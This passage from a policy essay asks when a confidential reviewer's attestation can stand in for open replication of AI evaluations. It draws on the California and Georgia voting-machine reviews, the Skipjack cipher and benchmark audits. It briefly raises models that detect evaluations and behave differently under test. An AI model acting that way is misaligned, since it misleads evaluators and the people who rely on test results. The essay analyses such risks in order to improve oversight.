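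The court released a redacted version of Halderman's report on 14 June 2023, nearly two years after he finished it, and MITRE's report appeared at the same time. Halderman and Springall replied that MITRE had not tested the machine and had assumed that officials' controls worked. In January 2021, outsiders had entered the election office in Coffee County, Georgia, and copied the state's voting software. More than two dozen computer scientists and election security experts asked MITRE to withdraw its report. Georgia's officials sided with MITRE and said they would install Dominion's updated software only after the 2024 presidential election because the job was too large to finish safely sooner. In 2025 Totenberg ruled that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so the court never decided who was right about the machines.

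This dispute repeats the 2007 argument about procedures. Halderman showed what the machine would let an attacker do, and MITRE estimated whether an attacker could get into a position to do it. MITRE was right that someone who wants to change a statewide result has to reach many machines. But its conclusion depended on the controls, which had already failed in at least one office, in Coffee County, before MITRE wrote. The evidence released so far favors Halderman. While the report was sealed, outside experts couldn't test either side's case, and Georgia held its 2022 elections with only CISA's summary to go on.

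### Terms that worked

| Review | Who arranged access | Time with the material | When the findings came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Sequoia code | Secretary of State | Six weeks | 13 days after the reviewers finished |
| Ohio, academic teams | Secretary of State | Ten weeks | One week after they finished |
| New Jersey | Judge, for the plaintiffs' expert | July and August 2008 | 45 days after delivery, with redactions |
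| Georgia | Judge, for the plaintiffs' expert | Twelve weeks | Almost two years after completion, with redactions |

The state reviews went better partly because the public official who appointed the reviewers needed an answer. Sequoia could complain about the red team's methods, but it couldn't easily claim that the team was working for its opponents. Vendors could make that claim about Appel and Halderman, and Halderman's supporters could say that Dominion had paid for MITRE's opinion. State appointment doesn't guarantee neutrality, since the official may have campaigned on the issue, but it prevents the vendor from choosing the reviewer. The California vendors still paid half the cost.

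A right to publish is much stronger when it comes with a date that the vendor can't move. In California, the legal deadline for Bowen's decision forced the release of the reports. Ohio released its reports under its public records law. Halderman had no date, and Appel had one, but the judge who set it cancelled it after hearing from Sequoia.

The separate annex did the most to make quick publication possible. Bishop and Wagner write that they had to convey how serious the faults were without giving attackers a "road map". They could do this because the reviewers wrote the public version themselves and knew which sentences were dangerous. The teams released more than 300 pages of code analysis that way. In Georgia, the court in effect treated the whole report as an annex for two years, even though CISA needed only a few months to write a public summary without instructions for attackers. A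 reviewer of an AI evaluation could write both documents from the start, with numbered markers in the public one, and give the annex to a government body as well as the developer. Transluce's arrangement with OpenAI includes something like an annex, but it goes to a committee of OpenAI's foundation.

### How AI evaluations differ

California's reviewers examined the voting machines themselves, whereas someone reviewing a withheld AI evaluation checks another person's test. The closest equivalent in California was the group that read the laboratories' reports. The voting reviews are therefore best understood as separate tests that discredited the original ones. They are strong evidence that confidential testing by a paid, accredited body can be poor for years without anyone noticing, but weaker evidence that reading the laboratories' paperwork would have revealed those flaws.

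Source code is also fixed. Version 3.1.012 of Sequoia's central software contains the same lines for every reader, and a reviewer with the annex can go to the line and see the fault. But a model's score depends on elicitation, so the developer's 31% and the reviewer's 44% in the invented hacking test were both correct. No one can find out what a model can do by reading its parameters, so an AI annex has to record how the reviewer got her result, including the exact model version, prompts, harness, number of attempts and transcripts.

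The red team's test-mode attack is the closest parallel between Sequoia's machines and AI models. A machine that counts votes correctly only while officials are testing it would pass every certification, much as a model that detects an evaluation might. But someone had to write and install the software that did this, and a reviewer could in principle find it in the machine. A model may learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it, and reviewers have no comparable way to find this in its parameters.

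The biggest difference is that California could act on the result, because no county could use a voting system without the state's approval. ES&S lost approval for InkaVote Plus when it missed the review and regained approval after submitting the system. California Elections Code *§ 19200* still refers to the conditions from 2007 and to the state's power to decertify the older systems at any time. Bowen could also approve a system with restrictions, such as a limit of one touchscreen per polling place. No American agency has to approve an AI model before its release, and a developer that turns a reviewer away can keep selling the model. The EU's AI Act comes closer, because it lets the European Commission seek to have a model restricted or withdrawn.

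Once every county has replaced a faulty program, the state can publish the annex without much risk, as Georgia could have done after an update. Part of an AI annex may have to stay confidential permanently, because a dangerous question about a pathogen remains dangerous long after the model it tested is out of use. However, AI developers have less excuse than Dominion or Sequoia for delaying the reviewer's conclusions, because a corrected score gives an attacker little to use, unlike news of a weak password in a voting machine.

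## Whether an attestation can stand in for open replication

If a pathogen question must stay secret permanently, the public can never repeat the test that uses it, and readers will get at most an attestation. People who work on AI evaluation disagree about how much readers lose as a result.

### Three views

Brundage and colleagues are the most hopeful about confidential review. They argue that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of an evaluation, whether its conclusions generalise, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings, but that a reviewer with access to records and staff can find out. They want auditors to make their own procedures transparent and reproducible where possible, and they don't claim that audits make published methods unnecessary. But if publishing a method would be dangerous, they treat a sufficiently deep audit as a sound basis for trust.

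In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), the country's AI safety institute writes that evaluators should maximise transparency and let others repeat their work where feasible. Britain's AISI called the post "a case for maximum transparency" in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Canadian institute makes exceptions for dangerous datasets, lessons from attacking models, and test sets that would lose their value if a model trained on them. Even then, it wants evaluators to publish how they built and checked a dataset, possibly with invented examples, and to share the sensitive part only with trusted bodies.

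Transluce also sees confidential access as an addition to public work. It says embedded assessments, including its own pilot at OpenAI, "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency, accountability, and oversight". It plans to continue its public research and support wider access for other researchers.

Sceptics worry that an attestation can make weak work look sound. Bak-Coleman criticised AEF-1 on the grounds that accurate answers to narrow questions can give a false impression of independence. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that a company could promise outside audits and then choose auditors without the skill or independence to provide meaningful assurance. Brundage and colleagues also worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". American voting machines had passed secret laboratory tests before California's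 reviewers found them badly insecure.

Each view is right about some of the things that replication is for.

### What replication does

Open replication is a rather blunt way to catch fraud. If the developer of the hacking test reports 31% and a stranger gets 44%, the stranger can't tell whether the developer lied or used a worse harness. A reviewer with the logs, the computing records and access to staff has a better chance of finding out. McCaslin and colleagues mention the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Someone with only the published results couldn't have seen what was missing, but an auditor with the full files might have.

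An outside researcher trying to replicate a result deters fraud better than a confidential reviewer does, because the developer doesn't choose her and can't easily stop her from testing a model once it is on sale. METR said after its 2025 pilot with Anthropic that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. An attestation is therefore good evidence against fraud only if the reviewer controls something the developer can't easily fake, such as a rerun on a model version that a custodian holds.

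Attestations are best at catching execution errors. One careful reviewer with complete records can find a crashed server or a miscounted answer, and more reviewers would mostly find the same errors. McCaslin and colleagues point out that evaluation teams often work under intense time pressure before a release, so such errors are likely. The French agency cascad already certifies this kind of accuracy for economists.

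*Catching design faults.* Spotting a design fault can take unusual knowledge. Suppose only one competent reader in twenty would notice that the 48 laboratory questions give the model a written procedure, when a novice would start from a symptom. A review team of five has a 23% chance of including such a reader. If 200 competent people read a published test, the chance that at least one would notice is over 99.9%, though it is doubtful that so many would read an obscure test. The developer can also attract many of those readers by publishing a good description of the format without the questions. That description would be enough to reveal this particular fault.

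A result is fragile if a modest change in the prompts, tools or model version would overturn it. A reviewer can try several such changes during her visit, but if the method is published, other people can keep trying for years, using techniques that nobody had thought of when she signed her attestation.

An attestation can't let others build on the method. A statement that one developer's elicitation was excellent doesn't help another developer elicit its own model. Reed and colleagues found that each of the three model reports they examined included useful details that the others lacked, so the companies could have improved by copying each other. A reviewer who works with several companies may carry general lessons between them, but a confidentiality agreement limits what she can pass on.

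### The Skipjack cipher

Cryptography provides an unusually good test of these ideas, because experts reviewed a secret design in confidence and the government later published it.

In April 1993 the American government announced a plan for encrypted communications that police could still intercept with legal authority. The plan used Skipjack, a cipher that the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed and classified as secret. The President promised that respected outside experts could study the cipher and report publicly on it. The standards agency NIST chose whom to invite, and five experts accepted.

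*SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) describes about five weeks of work by five reviewers. Skipjack's designer explained every feature to them, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team presented its results. The reviewers thought an evaluation on the NSA's scale would take many years of labour, so they concentrated on how the agency had designed and tested the cipher. They also ran some tests of their own on an NSA computer, with programming help from NSA staff. One reviewer, David Maher, worked for AT&T and was then working on using the Skipjack chip in one of the company's telephone security products.

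The reviewers concluded that there was no significant risk of anyone breaking the Skipjack cipher by trying every possible key in the next 30 to 40 years, or by finding a shortcut. They added that its strength did not depend on keeping its design secret.

The government published the design of the Skipjack cipher on 24 June 1998. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues circulated their first findings the next day, after several hours of analysis, in *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (1998). Skipjack scrambles a message in 32 rounds, and cryptographers often judge a cipher's strength by how many rounds they can defeat. By 1999 Biham's group had an attack on 31 of the 32 rounds.

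*Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) describes an attack on 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds. It uses a pattern of differences between two messages that can never occur across 24 of the rounds. If decrypting with a trial key produces the pattern, the key must be wrong, so an attacker can eliminate keys until only the right one is left. The attack needs about 17 billion messages chosen by the attacker and over two million terabytes of memory, and it is only slightly faster than trying every key. It does not apply directly to all 32 rounds.

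The 1993 attestation was therefore not wrong, since the attack never reached the full cipher. The five reviewers had answered the question they were asked, but they had not told readers how thin the safety margin was, which open study then revealed. *Initial Observations on Skipjack* (1999), a later paper from Biham's group, concludes that Skipjack lacks "a conservative design with a large margin of safety". When the group removed three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations, which are simple steps that combine two numbers, they could break the altered version on a personal computer in seconds.

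The reviewers had even looked for attacks of the same family by tracing how a small change in a message spreads through the cipher, but the attack on 31 rounds used a new variant of that technique. Confidential reviewers can use only the methods known at the time, and outsiders can't apply better ones until the material is public.

Publication also exposed mistakes by the attackers. A second group of researchers claimed an attack on 28 rounds, but in 2001 another cryptographer, Granboulan, found that it does not work. If the five reviewers had made a comparable mistake in 1993, no outsider could have corrected it for five years.

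The Skipjack example makes the case for publication look stronger than it is for AI evaluations. Publishing a well-designed cipher does not weaken it, as the five reviewers said of Skipjack, but a test loses much of its value once models can train on its questions. A developer may also replace a model within months, before outside researchers have had time to find many flaws.

### Errors in secret and public benchmarks

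In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, the mostly secret set of mathematics problems that it runs and OpenAI funded. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. Some of those errors may not have affected any scores. But the benchmark had been in use for about a year and a half, and a reviewer who attested to a company's reported score during that time could have checked it correctly against a faulty answer key.

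Public benchmarks have errors too. SWE-bench Verified is an open set of 500 software problems, and developers had competed on it for some time before OpenAI published an audit in February 2026 of 138 problems that models often failed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had test cases that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, and the rest may contain more. In a test for dangerous abilities, such errors would make a model look safer than it is.

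The two percentages don't show that secret benchmarks are less reliable, since OpenAI audited only the problems that models found hard. Publishing the benchmark labelled "Verified" had not kept errors out of it either. In both cases the correction came from a well-resourced organisation with a stake in the benchmark, roughly the kind that could also do a confidential review.

Readers can check OpenAI's audit by reading a test case and seeing whether it rejects a good solution, but they mostly have to take Epoch's word for its corrections. Openness had a drawback, though, because OpenAI's audit also found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench problems during training.

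### What developers have promised

Outsiders can repeat a secret test only if the developer lets them. Stelling and colleagues, of the research group SaferAI, examined how far companies had committed to allowing this. They scored 12 companies' safety frameworks, which are published policies for managing catastrophic risks, from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria.

Anthropic scored highest on letting third parties replicate its evaluations, with 50%, and OpenAI came next with 25%. Both had kept discretion over whether to allow replication. No company scored above 25% on letting outsiders vet or contribute to its evaluation protocols. Ten of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on replication of their safeguard tests. All 12 scored zero on committing to let outsiders report their findings without interference.

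Promises of audits were more common, but most cover something else. Anthropic promised an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had followed its procedures, and explicitly excluded the quality of the results. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, scored 90% for promising annual outside audits of its compliance with its framework. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write that framework.

These scores measure what companies promise, and companies may do more or less than that. Anthropic has since given METR far more access than its framework required, while xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed to sharing evaluation results. The scores also rest on Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026, so they may no longer describe the company fairly. Still, from the frameworks alone, a reader could not have expected any outsider to repeat any particular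 test.

### What STREAM asks when details are withheld

STREAM, the reporting checklist from McCaslin and colleagues, has the clearest existing rule on when an attestation may replace publication. The developer must confirm in its model report that it gave the specific withheld detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and the party's attestation must be relevant to that detail. A general statement that experts reviewed the evaluation would not be enough.

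STREAM's requirement depends on what the developer withholds. If it can't show that elicitation was thorough without revealing sensitive details, the attestation should confirm that the elicitation was rigorous. The requirement is looser for methods of getting around a model's safeguards. A developer may omit those details once it has shared them with at least one third party.

McCaslin and colleagues still expect developers to publish a good deal about a dangerous test. In their sample question about modifying a pathogen, they hide the organism's name and the laboratory steps but leave the structure of the task visible. They also give the approximate length of some hidden passages and rank the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty. These details could show a biologist what kind of knowledge the test demands and would be of almost no use to a terrorist.

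One weakness of the rule is that it protects proprietary methods on the same terms as information that threatens national security. Publishing a recipe for a pathogen could harm anyone, while publishing a trade secret mainly harms the company that owns it. Nobody can build on an attested detail, yet it earns the same marks as a published one. If the checklist marked attested items separately, readers could see how much of a high score depends on attestation.

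Developers had not used attestations for the most important gaps. Reed and colleagues would have accepted them for details withheld as sensitive, yet all three reports left the same seven criteria unmet, including those on sample questions and elicitation. The reports came out before the checklist did, so the companies weren't ignoring it. Reed and colleagues also argue that a developer could publish a single example and still keep many of the benefits of a private benchmark.

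### Partial substitutes

Several arrangements can recover some of what a secret protocol loses, and each helps with different faults.

Suppose two reviewers check the same 200 hacking tasks without talking to each other. The first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and eight errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found eight of the first one's 12, or two-thirds, so her 10 errors are probably about two-thirds of the total. That suggests 15 errors altogether, of which the pair have found 14. If only three errors were on both lists, the same reasoning would suggest a total of 40, with 21 still undiscovered.

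Two reviewers can search for errors separately and use the overlap between their lists to estimate the total, including errors that both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to notice the same easy errors, but they can publish the counts without revealing any tasks. The five experts who reviewed the Skipjack cipher divided up the work and merged their evaluations into a joint report, so readers could not see where separate judgements had agreed. Having two reviewers helps little against a developer that hides evidence, since it would hide the evidence from both.

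ISED proposes that impartial bodies, including government institutes, withhold part of a benchmark from publication. If a model scores 80% on the public part and 55% on the hidden part, it has probably seen the public questions or very similar ones. The public part also lets outsiders rerun the test and criticise its design. The post warns that evaluators have to withhold a large proportion, because developers can use the released questions to generate similar training data.

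For the laboratory test, the public part could be about harmless bacteria. A model whose developer had removed information about pathogens from its training data would then do better on the public questions than on the hidden ones. Outsiders would overestimate the danger, and would have trouble telling whether the gap came from the filtered training data or from contamination.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. Skipjack's reviewers based their forecast of 30 to 40 years on a stated assumption, that the cost of computing would halve every 18 months, so any reader could check later whether it still held. They stated no such condition for their conclusion about shortcuts, although that conclusion depended on the attack methods known in 1993.

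An attestation on the hacking test could be set to lapse after six months, or earlier if the developer retrains the model or someone publishes a method that raises scores on similar tasks by five points. Expiry prevents an old result from misleading people if the reviewer keeps a public list of lapsed attestations, but it doesn't find faults in the test.

*Later release* comes closest to open replication, because outsiders eventually get the real material. A developer could publish the hacking tasks once software makers have fixed the weaknesses those tasks exploit, and laboratory questions about harmless procedures once it has replaced them. By then the model may be out of use and the result too late to affect anybody's decision. But readers would learn whether the reviewer had missed anything obvious, and she would know from the start that outsiders were going to check her work. To check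 the score, outsiders would also need the old model.

The most dangerous pathogen questions cannot be released later. The best substitute for release is probably a second review, a year or two after the first, by a vetted reviewer whom neither the developer nor the first reviewer chose.

### When a reader may rely on an attestation

| What the reader wants to know | Rely on the attestation if | Be doubtful if |
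|---|---|---|
| Did the developer report the score correctly? | The reviewer regraded the answers, or reran the test on a version of the model she could identify | She relied on what staff told her |
| Did the developer hide other runs? | She had a full list of runs and checked it against computing records | The developer chose the files or refused the list |
| Are the questions and the answer key right? | Two qualified reviewers checked them separately and published how many errors each found | One reviewer checked a sample that the developer picked |
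| Does the test measure the danger? | The developer published the design and a sample question, and the reviewer gave her reasons | The reviewer's verdict is the only evidence |
| Does the model lack the ability? | Several teams recently tried realistic methods and failed to bring it out; even then, treat this as provisional | The attestation doesn't describe the elicitation |
| Does the result still hold? | The attestation states when it lapses, and none of those conditions has been met | The developer has changed the model, or better tools have appeared |
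| Can other people use or improve the method? | Never, because this requires a published method | Always |
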